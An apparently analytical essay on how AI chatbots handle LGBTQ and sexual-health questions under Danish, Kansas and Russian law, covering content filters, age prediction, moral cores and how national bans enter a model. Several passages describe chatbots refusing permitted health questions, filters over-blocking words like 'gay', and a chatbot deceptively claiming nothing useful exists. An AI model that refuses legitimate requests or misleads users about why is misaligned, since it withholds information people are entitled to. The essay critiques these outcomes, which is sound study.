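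Verdross (1976), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Verdross*, accepted most of the judgment but sided with the parents. He thought a school could teach the biology of reproduction to everyone, but that information about sexual practices and contraception affects a child's conscience however neutrally the teacher presents it. Mawhinney (2025), in *Compulsory curricula and human rights*, also criticises courts' reliance on the "objective, critical and pluralistic" test. She judges the test by what she considers the core purpose of the parents' right, preventing a state monopoly over education, which could exist even if every lesson were accurate and balanced.

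The European Social Charter, a separate treaty, also requires states to provide health education without discrimination. In 2009 the European Committee of Social Rights, which supervises the Charter, found that Croatia had breached this duty over a biology textbook that blamed homosexual relations for spreading sexually transmitted diseases. The duty binds governments, so a chatbot company doesn't acquire it by answering teenagers' questions. A state school that delegates its sex education to a chatbot is still bound by the duty, and would need the chatbot to answer students' questions.

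### Parents who want their children excused

Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five LGBTQ-inclusive storybooks for primary school pupils in the 2022–2023 school year. At first the school board told parents when teachers would use the books and let them withdraw their children. Within a year it ended the opt-out, partly because, it said, it could not handle the growing number of requests without disrupting lessons. Parents of several faiths sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the parents were entitled to a preliminary injunction. While the litigation continues, the board must notify them before a teacher uses such a book and excuse their children from the lesson.

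Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied on religious parents' right to direct their children's upbringing. Alito called the books "unmistakably normative", whereas the board had described the lessons as mere exposure to ideas. He reasoned that the books present same-sex weddings as cause for celebration and suggest that love alone makes a marriage acceptable. He added that the board had encouraged teachers to reinforce this view with young children, who tend to believe their teachers. The board's claim that it could not manage opt-outs also looked weak, since it allowed them in other circumstances. *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons* (Howe, 2025) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas went further, writing that the disruption the board complained of was "a product of its own design" because the board had included the books in everyday English lessons.

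Alito and the Russian courts both noticed that a warm portrayal of a same-sex wedding conveys that the marriage is as good as any other. Russia keeps such portrayals from every child, while the American ruling lets parents withdraw their own child and leaves the book in the classroom for the rest. Uddin (2025), in *Mahmoud v. Taylor, pluralism, and public education*, therefore reads the decision as a defence of pluralism, not a broad licence to erase LGBTQ people from public schools.

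Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that schools might drop books rather than manage opt-outs. A school with little money may find this cheaper than sending notices, supervising the pupils who leave class and risking a lawsuit. Russian streaming services made much the same calculation when they cut scenes without being ordered to. If enough schools drop books, parents' right to withdraw their own children will also limit what other children read at school.

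Someone can make the parental argument without disapproving of gay people. A right that shields families from the state's moral teaching would also let two mothers in Kazan keep their son out of a lesson teaching that families like his are a distortion. Parents also know things about their child that ministry officials don't, such as whether an eight-year-old is curious or frightened, and they will be there when he has questions later. But as with Hungary's law, a parent's authority over one child can't justify a ban for everyone's children, and that authority weakens as the child grows up.

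The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every state except the United States has ratified, gives children their own right to seek and receive information. The committee that supervises it said in 2016 that adolescents should be able to get information on sexual and reproductive health without barriers such as needing someone else's consent. Adolescents need this information themselves because they are the ones at risk of infection. A girl who doesn't have the words to describe sexual abuse by an uncle can't report it. A gay teenager whose parents object to the subject is the least able to ask about it at home, and so most needs another source.

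Parents can reply that a right to information doesn't make every source suitable at every age, and that facts about sex are usually taught along with somebody's values. That argument is reasonable for the storybooks, but it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that condoms reduce the risk of HIV, which is true whatever a family thinks of same-sex marriage. Verdross would have disagreed about contraception, but his position would leave a fifteen-year-old dependent on whatever his parents chose to tell him.

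A chatbot can offer something like an opt-out without disrupting a class. Parents can already link a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own, with the teenager's permission, and adjust some of its behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A setting that blocked graphic sexual content would treat equivalent gay and straight content alike, but one that blocked only gay content would have the company enforce an LGBTQ content ban in each household that turned it on. In a country like Britain, the teenager might then have a discrimination claim.

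### Kansas's definition of "harmful to minors"

Many American states forbid giving minors sexual material that is "harmful to minors". Kansas's law, published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes as *Promotion to minors of material harmful to minors*, defines sexual conduct to include "acts of masturbation, homosexuality, sexual intercourse" and certain kinds of intimate touching, but does not list heterosexuality.

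A photograph of a man and a woman kissing can't be harmful under this definition, because nothing in it appears on the list. A similar photograph of two men might count as homosexuality, which is on the list but which the statute doesn't define. The phrase "acts of" probably narrows the term, but nobody knows whether a kiss is an act of homosexuality.

The second photograph would still have to meet three further conditions. The average adult, applying contemporary community standards, would have to find that it appeals predominantly to a "prurient interest in sex" and that it is patently offensive by adult standards of what suits minors. A reasonable person would have to find that it lacks serious literary, scientific, educational, artistic or political value for minors. An ordinary kiss should fail at least the first condition. The statute also gives a defence to schools teaching an approved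 course and to public libraries following their usual policies. Kansas law therefore applies different tests to the two photographs but allows both if judges apply it properly.

In 2024 the Kansas Legislature applied this old definition to the internet. *Senate Bill No. 394* requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if at least 25 per cent of the pages viewed there in a month contain material harmful to minors. Each unchecked visit can bring a civil penalty of $500 to $10,000, and a parent whose child got in can sue for damages of at least $50,000.

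The age check is a civil requirement, adults keep their access once they prove their age, and the three conditions still apply. A News From The States column therefore overstated the law when it claimed that the legislature had criminalised a huge swath of writing about LGBTQ people being themselves. But Max Kautsch, a media lawyer quoted in the column, was right that the law does not define its key word. Metro Weekly reports that John Carmichael, a state legislator, told a newspaper that one judge might allow a work that another called a crime and a third called English literature.

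Early enforcement has targeted pornography. HPPR's *Kansas parent sues 4 porn sites that her son visited* (2025) describes a suit by the mother of a fourteen-year-old against Jerkmate, Chaturbate and other adult sites. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, but that law did not list homosexuality, so the Kansas wording remains untested. The Kansas Supreme Court removed a similar disparity in *State v. Limon* (2005), when it struck out a provision that limited the state's reduced penalties for voluntary sex between teenagers to opposite-sex couples.

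A general-purpose chatbot will probably stay far below the 25 per cent threshold. A commercial advice site for gay teenagers is at greater risk, because nearly every page could count towards it if a judge ignored the three conditions. The larger danger for an AI provider is that an engineer copies the list of sexual conduct into a filter without the conditions. The filter would then treat homosexuality as explicit wherever the chatbot operated, a restriction that goes beyond Kansas law.

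### Russia's ban on promoting childlessness

In 2024, Russia amended Article 6.21 to cover propaganda for refusing to have children. This provision differs from the rest of the article because it applies to anyone who recommends life without children, including a married man and woman. Legislators exempted religious organisations' material on monastic life and celibacy.

If a provider applied the ban on promoting childlessness worldwide, its chatbot would refuse to help a couple in Leeds write a positive essay about their decision not to have children. The couple could reasonably be annoyed but would probably have no legal claim, because British equality law does not protect childlessness as such. The ban is in the same article as the ban on LGBTQ propaganda, but it is more like the rule against pork because a straight couple and a gay couple would get the same refusal.

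Russia's ban is aimed at praise for never having children, not at advice on avoiding pregnancy this year, but it could still limit what chatbots say about contraception. A company facing fines may not trust a filter to tell the two apart, especially when a woman explains that she wants a long-acting contraceptive because she never wants children. If the company blocks the whole subject, a person whose heart condition makes pregnancy dangerous loses information that protects her life, and a clinic with a duty to advise her could not use the chatbot.

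### How AI providers separate education from erotica

The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow, says that they should not generate erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write a version without graphic detail. If a user asks what happens during vaginal intercourse, it should explain the biology, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

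The rule doesn't mention the sex of the couple, so a model that followed it exactly would answer questions about same-sex and opposite-sex couples alike. But the example about intercourse involves a man and a woman, and a model can generalise unevenly from the examples its developers choose. A tester would want to ask an equally plain question about two men and check that the answer was as plain.

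OpenAI sets its rule on erotica at what it calls the system level, so it can vary the rule, for instance by a user's age, but outside developers and users cannot. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes extra care with graphic or explicit content and with romantic or sexualised roleplay. It doesn't mention questions about sexual health, where extra care could mean either a gentler answer or a suggestion to ask an adult.

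To apply these settings, OpenAI has to know who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that software would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. When the estimate is uncertain, the company defaults to the teenage setting and lets adults prove their age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version that, since August, has automatically applied to users who the system judges are under 18 or who give an age from 13 to 17. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that some adults have complained that the software took them for teenagers.

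OpenAI had been exploring erotica for verified adults, but Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported in March that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. An adult misclassified as a minor therefore misses some franker conversation but not a whole category of fiction. If OpenAI revived the plan, its age estimates would matter much more.

Other companies have set different limits. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared how four models handled sexual requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused consistently, GPT-4o steered users towards something milder, Gemini 2.5 Flash was permissive up to a point, and DeepSeek-V3 enforced its limits erratically. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the comparison is a poor guide to what each company does today. It does show that the same request could get quite different answers before any government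 had intervened.

### Why filters for explicitness catch LGBTQ content

A well-drafted rule can still produce unequal results if the software that applies it has learned a misleading association. A typical filter learns from examples that people have labelled explicit or harmless. If the word "lesbian" appears more often on the pornographic pages in those examples than on the others, the filter will treat the word itself as evidence of pornography.

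Suppose everything else in a health question suggests odds of 1 to 4 that it is explicit, or a probability of 20 per cent. If "gay" is three times as common in explicit examples as in harmless ones, a simple filter triples the odds for a question containing that word to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If "husband" is half as common in explicit examples as in harmless ones, the odds for a woman's question about her husband fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. A filter for adults that blocks at 50 per cent passes both questions, while a stricter filter for teenagers that blocks at 30 per cent stops only the question containing "gay".

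The provider may have intended only to be more careful with children, but it now answers two matched questions differently. Lowering the threshold further, to 10 per cent, would make the treatment equal by blocking both, but it would also block teenagers' ordinary health questions.

In January 2025 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in her newsletter, User Mag, that Instagram had for months hidden posts under hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans from users with its sensitive-content filter switched on, as it is by default for teenagers. No law required the restriction. Meta, which owns Instagram, called it a mistake and lifted it after Lorenz asked about it.

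*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) examined a collection of web pages from which Google researchers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample, 22 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Modern filters assess whole sentences, so these percentages don't apply to them.

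Newer filters still react to the names of groups. Hartmann, Oueslati, Staufer and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries from four datasets to five commercial moderation services. The services were too quick to flag counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about several minorities, including LGBTQ people, yet missed much of the veiled hatred directed at these groups. The audit tested hate-speech detection, so it didn't measure how often a filter mistakes a gay teenager's question for erotica. Few audits send sexual-health chatbots the same question twice, once about a boyfriend and once about a girlfriend, so a provider would be wise to run its own.

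Newer filters that follow written instructions may be easier to correct. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies written as instructions for a model that classifies text. One covers "graphic sexual content", and a developer could add a sentence explaining that mentioning a same-sex partner doesn't make a question graphic. The developer would have to test whether the added sentence works. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that the policies are a starting point and don't reflect all of OpenAI's internal safeguards.

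### A fifteen-year-old's question in three places

A fifteen-year-old boy asks a chatbot how he and his boyfriend, also fifteen, can protect themselves if they have sex. A responsible chatbot would cover condoms and lubricant, testing, and vaccination against HPV and hepatitis. It would also explain that either of them can refuse or stop at any time, ask whether anyone is pressuring him, and tell him how to find a clinic. None of this requires erotic detail. The age of consent is 15 in Denmark and 16 in Kansas and Russia, but those laws govern sexual conduct and don't forbid telling a teenager how infections spread.

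A girl of the same age asks the matching question about her boyfriend. The table shows what a private company may do with the two questions in each place.

| Place | Answer both | Answer only the girl | Refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Lawful | Probably unlawful discrimination | Probably lawful |
| Kansas | Lawful, since the answer has educational value | Uncertain; some cities forbid discrimination by orientation | Lawful |
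| Russia | Probably breaks Article 6.21.2 | Complies with the LGBTQ content ban | Lawful |

In Denmark the boy has probably had lessons on the subject, because health and sex education is compulsory at school. Danish law has also forbidden businesses to discriminate by sexual orientation since 2022. A company that answers the girl but refuses him would have trouble justifying the difference.

Kansas poses less legal risk than it appears to. Advice on condoms and vaccines has educational value and doesn't appeal to a prurient interest, though a prosecutor might argue that the answer describes homosexuality. A nervous lawyer could still tell the company to block the answer, and probably nobody in Kansas would overrule her.

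Russia is the hard case because even a calm, accurate answer to the boy would portray a same-sex relationship to a minor. But refusing to answer would leave him to search elsewhere or guess.

As with the four requests in the previous section, refusing everyone is probably the only response that is lawful in all three places. A duty to answer would rule out even that, and the company would have such a duty if a Danish health authority hired it to answer young people's questions.

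The neutral advice to use condoms and get tested is not enough here, because the boy also needs to know about lubricant and which practices carry the highest risk of HIV. The chatbot can tell him without mentioning boyfriends if it organises the advice by sexual practice, since the same precautions apply to any couple. It is unclear whether a Russian court would accept that. The advice would also have to be franker about sex than an answer that simply mentioned two boys, so a filter for explicit content would be more likely to block it.

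## Whether a universal moral core should include the ban, the protection or neither

A Danish judge and a Russian judge would give a chatbot opposite instructions about the fifteen-year-old who asks how he and his boyfriend can protect themselves. A universal core has to apply in both countries, so whoever writes it can't defer to either judge. They need a moral reason to include the ban, include the protection or leave both out.

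The table compares how four kinds of moral core apply to two requests from Moscow. In one, a mother asks for the bedtime story about two princes. In the other, a police officer uploads the contents of a confiscated phone and asks which of the owner's contacts are probably gay.

| What the core contains | The mother's request | The police officer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Write the story | Refuse |
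| Respect for each society's sexual morality | Refuse, because Russia bans the story | Help, if local law punishes the people he finds |
| Only what nearly all moralities share | Follow local rules | Refuse, if the core counts this as persecution |
| Procedures such as disclosure and a right to leave | Follow local rules, but explain any refusal | Unsettled |

### Protecting people rather than a way of life

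In November 2006, human rights experts met in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, to set out what existing international law requires of states on sexual orientation and gender identity. Twenty-nine of them, from 25 countries, adopted *The Yogyakarta Principles* (2007). Principle 2 treats a distinction based on sexual orientation as discrimination if its purpose or effect is to impair equality before the law or the equal enjoyment of rights. Principle 19 covers the freedom to receive information about sexual orientation and bars states from using "public morality" to justify discriminatory restrictions on expression that affirms diverse orientations. Russia imposes such a restriction when it punishes a film for making gay and straight couples seem equivalent.

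The best reason to put equal treatment into the core is that people can accept it without approving of each other's lives. A Catholic and a Protestant may each believe that the other is damned and still agree that a baker must sell bread to both. Principle 21 likewise protects everyone's freedom of religion, but a state may not cite religion to justify discriminatory laws. An imam in Kazan could keep preaching that marriage is for a man and a woman, and would lose only the power to have the state silence people who disagree.

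Victor Madrigal-Borloz, then the UN's independent expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, defended a similar view in a 2023 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He argued that freedom of religion and the equality of LGBT people are compatible. The Council, a body of 47 elected states, created the post in 2016. Madrigal-Borloz succeeded its first holder, Vitit Muntarbhorn, who had co-chaired the Yogyakarta meeting.

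But the Yogyakarta Principles cover people's attitudes as well as how states treat people. Principle 2 calls for education programmes to eliminate prejudicial attitudes related to the idea that any sexual orientation is superior or inferior. The imam may hold such an attitude, so a state that followed this advice would be trying to change his mind. He could fairly reply that the state had taken sides between two ways of life.

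An AI provider can adopt the rule on treatment without adopting the programme of education. Its chatbot would write a toast for Anna and Petra as readily as one for Anna and Peter, and would also help the imam with his sermon. This narrower rule is much easier to defend, but it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks children must never see the two marriages treated as equals will consider the toast itself harmful.

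The authority of the Principles is also open to question, since no government adopted them. Their introduction describes them as affirming binding standards "with which all States must comply", but they end by asking the UN Human Rights Council to endorse them. The request is consistent with that description if the experts described the law correctly, and they had some support. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the main treaty on civil and political rights, decided in a case about Tasmania's sodomy law that the treaty's ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation. Governments that reject this reading say they never agreed to it. A company that cites the Principles is therefore relying on a serious legal opinion rather than a treaty that names LGBTQ people.

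### Leaving sexual morality to tradition

Governments that reject the Yogyakarta reading often appeal to tradition. In 2009 Russia presented a resolution on the "traditional values of humankind" to the UN Human Rights Council, which passed it by 26 votes to 15 with 6 abstentions. The resolution, *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2009), asked for a workshop on how such values can support human rights. Russia declined to define the values, according to *UN*, a critique by the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML). The Council passed a longer resolution, *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2012), by 25 votes to 15 with 7 abstentions.

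Both resolutions affirm that all cultures "share a common set of values", which is a claim about a universal core, so neither supports the view that outsiders may not judge a society's sexual morality. The 2012 resolution adds that nobody may invoke traditions to justify practices that are contrary to human dignity and violate international human rights law. A supporter of the Russian ban who cites that resolution would first have to show that the ban doesn't violate that law, but the European Court of Human Rights has found that it does.

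The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an association of 57 mostly Muslim-majority states, has tied rights more closely to a tradition. It adopted the Cairo Declaration in August 1990 and revised it in November 2020, according to *Cairo Declaration of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation on Human Rights*, an overview by Malaysia's human rights commission, SUHAKAM. The 1990 text made every right subject to Islamic Sharia. The preamble of the revised text, the OIC's *The Cairo Declaration of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation on Human Rights* (2021), still refers to a dignified life "in accordance with the Islamic values and principles". SUHAKAM lists both non-discrimination and the protection of family and marriage among the rights in the revised declaration, so applying it to two women who want to marry requires knowing which right prevails.

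Brookings' *The Organization of Islamic Cooperation's Declaration on Human Rights* argues that the OIC used the language of Sharia in 1990 to empower states and secure their sovereignty. It finds the revised declaration closer to international human rights law but still deficient on family values and freedom of speech. If Brookings is right about 1990, the original declaration protected governments at least as much as it protected a religious tradition. Protecting one may not protect the other, since a text that lets a government interpret scripture does little for a Muslim who reads it differently.

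The appeal to tradition is more persuasive as an argument about who should decide. Rules about sex are tied to marriage, inheritance and worship, and the people who live under them have a stake that an engineer in San Francisco lacks. OpenGlobalRights' *The forgotten Islamic human rights document* notes that critics have accused the UN human rights system of being too Western since it began. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, so a Kenyan may reasonably ask why an American company should tell his children what marriage is.

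Nicolas Bauer of the European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative Christian advocacy group, makes a related point about the EU's ruling against Hungary in *Is Wokism One of the EU's Values?* (2026). He distinguishes values, which inspire, from principles, which bind as legal norms. He argues that judges who enforce abstract values end up defining them, and so make political choices in the name of law. Slootmaeckers admires the ruling but gives Bauer some support in *The European Court of Justice's Hungary judgement*, which calls it "activist". He also thinks the sixteen member states backing the Commission gave the judges political cover. Bauer's complaint applies more strongly to an AI company. If its moral core contains only words such as "dignity" and "fairness", the staff who write the training examples will decide what the words mean, and unlike judges they don't have to publish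 their reasons.

However, history weakens the contrast between local tradition and foreign interference. British colonial governments wrote the sodomy laws of India, Kenya and Uganda. Kenyans may now sincerely regard such a law as their own, just as they may Christianity, but then they can't dismiss equality law merely because it came from abroad.

The argument about who decides doesn't support a worldwide ban either. If outsiders may not override Russian sexual morality, Russia may not override Canada's, and a company has no reason to refuse Anna's toast in Toronto. Some defenders of tradition want more than local control. C-Fam's *Islamic Human Rights Body Comes Out Against Woke Agenda* reports that the OIC's human rights commission called norms favouring LGBT people "contrary to universal human rights". Anyone who wants the ban in a universal core has to argue that it is right for every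 society, and so has to defend the outside interference that would be wrong if each society should settle the question for itself.

### Why counting countries settles nothing

Counting governments' votes would do little to help a provider avoid these arguments, as the record of the UN Human Rights Council shows. The Council passed the traditional values resolutions, but it also created the post of independent expert on sexual orientation and gender identity, by 23 votes to 18 with 6 abstentions. South Africa voted for the 2009 resolution three years after it had legalised same-sex marriage, so a vote for traditional values wasn't necessarily a vote for a ban. Hungary voted against both traditional values resolutions, the second time under Viktor Orbán, nine years before his party passed a ban.

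The result would also depend on what the provider counts. Counting states gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, while counting people would let a few populous countries outvote the rest. With either method, the provider would still have to justify letting the majority decide what a chatbot may write for the minority.

Opinion surveys at least measure the views of individuals. In Pew Research Center figures published in 2023 for 32 places, support for legal same-sex marriage ranged from 92 per cent in Sweden to 2 per cent in Nigeria, with 68 per cent in Japan and 31 per cent in Hungary. In a 2019 Pew survey, 14 per cent of Russians thought society should accept homosexuality. Acceptance had risen sharply since 2002 in South Korea, from 25 to 44 per cent, and in Kenya, from 1 to 14 per cent. Neither side has close to unanimous support across the places surveyed,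 and a moral core that copied the majority view of 2002 would already be out of date in some countries.

These answers don't measure support for content bans. A Hungarian may oppose same-sex marriage and still object when an official fines a bookshop over *Heartstopper*. The 14 per cent figure may also understate acceptance in Russia, because some Russians would not admit an unpopular view to a pollster.

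Even an accurate figure would leave out the more basic fact that gay Russians are Russians. When a provider adopts "the Russian view" of the story about two princes, it counts a gay man in Kazan as a supporter of the law that silences him. It sides with the Russians who control the legislature over other members of the same society. WLUML similarly observes that women's rights defenders have long tried to reclaim their traditions from reactionaries. People within a tradition usually disagree about what it requires, and an outsider who asks a government for the answer hears only one side.

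A relativist, who thinks moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards, can reasonably reply that every society contains people who reject its norms. Denmark protects gay customers from discrimination, and some Danes think it shouldn't. If dissent means Russia has no shared view, Denmark has none either, and the critic of the Russian ban can't appeal to Danish values. The relativist may add that the critic has assumed the conclusion by treating individuals as the units that matter, as liberal societies do.

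The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a minority proves the majority wrong just by existing. But a Dane may publish a book against same-sex marriage, while a Russian may not publish one in favour of it. The ban therefore restricts the discussion through which Russians could change their view, and it makes their present view look more settled than it may be. The relativist can answer that open discussion is only a liberal value. The two sides will not agree beyond that point, but the provider still cannot claim that it merely reports what a culture thinks.

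Even if relativism were true, it wouldn't follow that the provider should defer to Russia. If each society's standards are right for that society, a Canadian company may follow Canadian standards, including any that require Canadians to resist discrimination abroad. A duty to respect every culture equally would have to apply across cultures, and relativists deny that any moral duty does.

### A core that contains only what moralities share

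Some philosophers have looked for moral rules that people with very different starting points can accept. Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of a march in Prague in 1989, where people carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once, though he and the marchers might have disagreed about how a just country should organise health care. He calls the full morality of a particular society *thick* and the small part that strangers recognise in each other *thin*. His examples of thin rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against murder, torture and oppression.

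A core limited to thin rules, such as one against torture, would let each country decide whether to allow the story about two princes. Such a core is attractive because it is modest. A Muslim in Jakarta, a Catholic in Kraków and an atheist in Stockholm can each accept a rule against torture for their own reasons, without having to accept the company's opinion about marriage.

John Rawls's *overlapping consensus* is more demanding than a list of what existing doctrines have in common. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls describes citizens who hold different religions and philosophies and endorse the same principles of justice, each from within their own outlook. He started from the idea of citizens as free and equal, and expected reasonable doctrines to support the principles that followed from it. People who would use state power to suppress other reasonable views fall outside his consensus,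 so it is hard to cite him in favour of leaving the Russian ban alone.

Rawls's later book on international relations, *The Law of Peoples* (1999), comes closer to a thin core. Rawls accepts that some decent societies are not liberal and asks them to respect only a short list of human rights. The list includes formal equality, the rule that similar cases be treated similarly. Like the fairness formula from machine learning, that rule doesn't specify which cases are similar.

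Walzer also gives a reason for caution about building a system this way. He thinks that people start with thick moralities and find the thin one inside them in a crisis, so the thin rules can't serve as a foundation for everything else. A chatbot has to do something when the mother asks for her story. If the core doesn't cover her request, the response will depend on somebody else's thick morality, and in Moscow that will be the legislature's. The rules that all countries share contain neither the ban nor the protection, so the provider can't use them to decide whether to give the legislature that role.

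### Silence about stories and help with persecution

The police officer with the confiscated phone is a harder test of a thin core than the mother. A core can have no rule about what a chatbot writes for children and still have one against helping to hunt people down. The mother only goes without a story if the chatbot refuses her, while the people whose details are on the phone may lose their jobs, their liberty or their lives if it helps the officer.

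General rules can protect LGBTQ people without mentioning sexual orientation. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, states that no person or community should be harmed or subordinated at any stage of an AI system's life, and that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance. OpenAI's red-line principles likewise rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. A gang that wants a list of gay men to beat up is an easy case because almost every moral code forbids the attack.

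The case becomes difficult when the punishment is legal. In Uganda, where gay sex and its promotion are crimes, an officer could insist that he is enforcing the law, as he would against thieves. A chatbot can't determine whether he is right from a thin core that only forbids "persecution". Answering that gay people have done nothing that deserves punishment means accepting the main premise of the equal-treatment view. *The Yogyakarta Principles plus 10* (2017), a supplement to the original text, accepts it openly in Principle 33, which sets out a right to freedom from criminalisation and sanction based on sexual orientation or gender identity.

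A rule about methods would avoid part of the dispute. It could forbid the chatbot to infer a named person's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from private data so that someone can punish them. The rule would protect a Christian convert in one country, a Muslim in another and a gay man in both. Many people who condemn homosexuality would want the rule to protect their own relatives abroad, so it could reasonably belong to a shared core. Some governments would reject it, but Walzer's thin morality depends on the moral views people share rather than on government approval, so it still prohibits torture even though some governments torture prisoners.

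Even this rule is not neutral, because it treats sexual orientation like religion rather than like a crime such as theft. But it is a much smaller commitment than requiring the story about two princes everywhere, and it prevents a far worse harm. If a provider can't accept the rule, the officer decides what happens to the people whose details are on the phone.

A chatbot that obeys a local ban by refusing to answer can still help officials persecute the people who ask. Suppose it refuses a question about same-sex relationships from a fifteen-year-old in Russia and records his account, his question and the reason for the refusal. The company then holds a list of people who asked about same-sex relationships, and an official can demand it. A universal moral core that permits local bans but forbids help with persecution would have to cover these records as well as the chatbot's answers. The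 company could delete the recorded reason after refusing, or never attach it to an account.

### What UNESCO's member states agreed on

UNESCO's recommendation is the closest thing to a universal core for AI that governments have negotiated. UNESCO says 193 member states adopted it by acclamation. It lists, in several places, grounds that should not affect a person's worth or access to AI, but none of these lists includes sexual orientation.

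UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written by 24 independent experts, did name "sexual orientation and gender identity" in its passages on dignity, diversity and fairness. Governments then negotiated the text online in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that delegates left two paragraphs unsettled in April because of the list of protected grounds. A working group drew up a new list, which the full meeting at first didn't approve. Delegates returned to the list in later consultations and used it throughout the text.

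The new list runs from race, colour and descent to disability, and ends with "any other grounds". The rapporteur doesn't record who objected to sexual orientation, so this evidence doesn't support attributing the deletion to a particular state. The negotiators added race, colour and descent to the same list, so a general wish for shorter lists explains this deletion poorly, though it might explain some cuts elsewhere in the text.

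The report gives more detail about related disputes. Russia objected to the phrase "gender diversity" in a paragraph about bringing more women into AI research, saying that not every country recognises the concept. The other delegates kept it. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", and Russia also wanted to delete "local customs and religious traditions" from the same paragraph. The delegates kept both, so under that paragraph states should take full account of local customs "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

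Every government could sign this text without settling the disagreement, because each could read the open phrases in its own way. Canada can count sexual orientation among "any other grounds", and Russia can deny that it belongs there. Taken literally, the phrase covers every ground, including sexual orientation but also a criminal record, so somebody has to decide which grounds deserve protection.

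An AI company that copied the recommendation into its moral core would have the same problem. Under one paragraph, companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export systems to countries without them, and should also respect the importing country's domestic legislation. A Canadian company that exports a chatbot to Russia would have to keep Canada's standards and obey Russia's ban, and the recommendation doesn't specify which takes priority when the mother asks for her story.

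The general language sometimes protects more than the list does. According to another paragraph, nobody should restrict the scope of "lifestyle choices, beliefs, opinions, expressions or personal experiences" at any stage of an AI system's life. A lawyer could quote that against building any LGBTQ content ban into a chatbot, but would have no court in which to enforce it, because states apply the recommendation voluntarily, a qualification the delegates accepted at Russia's request. The history suggests that a negotiated global text, though good evidence of what governments will tolerate in writing, does little to predict what they will do for a group they declined to name.

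### Agreeing on procedures instead of answers

Governments that disagree about whether to allow the story may still agree on how a chatbot should refuse it. Under UNESCO's recommendation, users should learn promptly why a company removed or otherwise treated content, and should be able to appeal. They should also be able to refuse to deal with an AI system and ask for a person.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a free society should let communities live by their own norms, even illiberal ones, as long as members may leave. By this reasoning, a chatbot could have a Russian setting that withholds the story if users know about the setting and can go elsewhere.

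If a chatbot tells the fifteen-year-old that local law prevents it from answering, he knows that an answer exists and that another source may have it. If it changes the subject or says there is nothing useful to know, he may conclude that there isn't and take a risk with his health. People on both sides of the moral dispute can object to that deception, since even a parent who wants the subject kept from her son has a reason to want a chatbot that doesn't lie to him about medicine.

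But a right to leave does little for someone with nowhere to go. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin raised this objection about girls in patriarchal communities, who may lack the education, money and confidence to leave before the community has arranged their lives. A fifteen-year-old in Kazan can't emigrate, and switching chatbots won't help if every legal service in Russia follows the same rule. An adult with savings, good English and friends in Berlin can leave much more easily, so the same formal right protects the adult far better.

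An appeal has a similar weakness, because the person who hears it needs a standard to apply. If the standard is the Russian ban, even a fair appeals officer will uphold the refusal every time. The police officer's request shows why procedures can't be the whole core. A company could publish a policy of identifying gay people for the authorities, explain each decision and let users close their accounts. It would meet the requirements for disclosure and a right to leave, but that right wouldn't help the people identified from the confiscated phone, who may never have used the chatbot.

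## How a national ban is built into an AI system

To comply with a national ban, a company can delete text about same-sex couples before it trains the model, train the model to avoid the subject, forbid the subject in a standing instruction, check each answer before the user sees it, or withdraw the service from the country. The method affects whether a chatbot can tell a fifteen-year-old that the law prevents it from answering, because it can do so only if that reason is still available to the system when it refuses.

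T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, an article about AI censorship in Russia, compares deletion, later training and output filters. It gives no durations, so the times in the table are rough estimates, as are all the entries for instructions and country blocks.

| Where the ban enters | Cost | Time to follow a new law | What the user sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Very high, since a change means training again | Months | Ignorance or an invented answer | The model fills gaps with falsehoods |
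| Post-training | Moderate | Weeks | A refusal or an approved answer in the model's own words | Unwanted answers slip through and harmless ones disappear |
| System instruction | Very low | Hours | A refusal, which can include the reason | The model applies it unevenly |
| Output filter | Low | Hours or days | A stock sentence, or an answer that vanishes | It stops harmless text and misses new wording |
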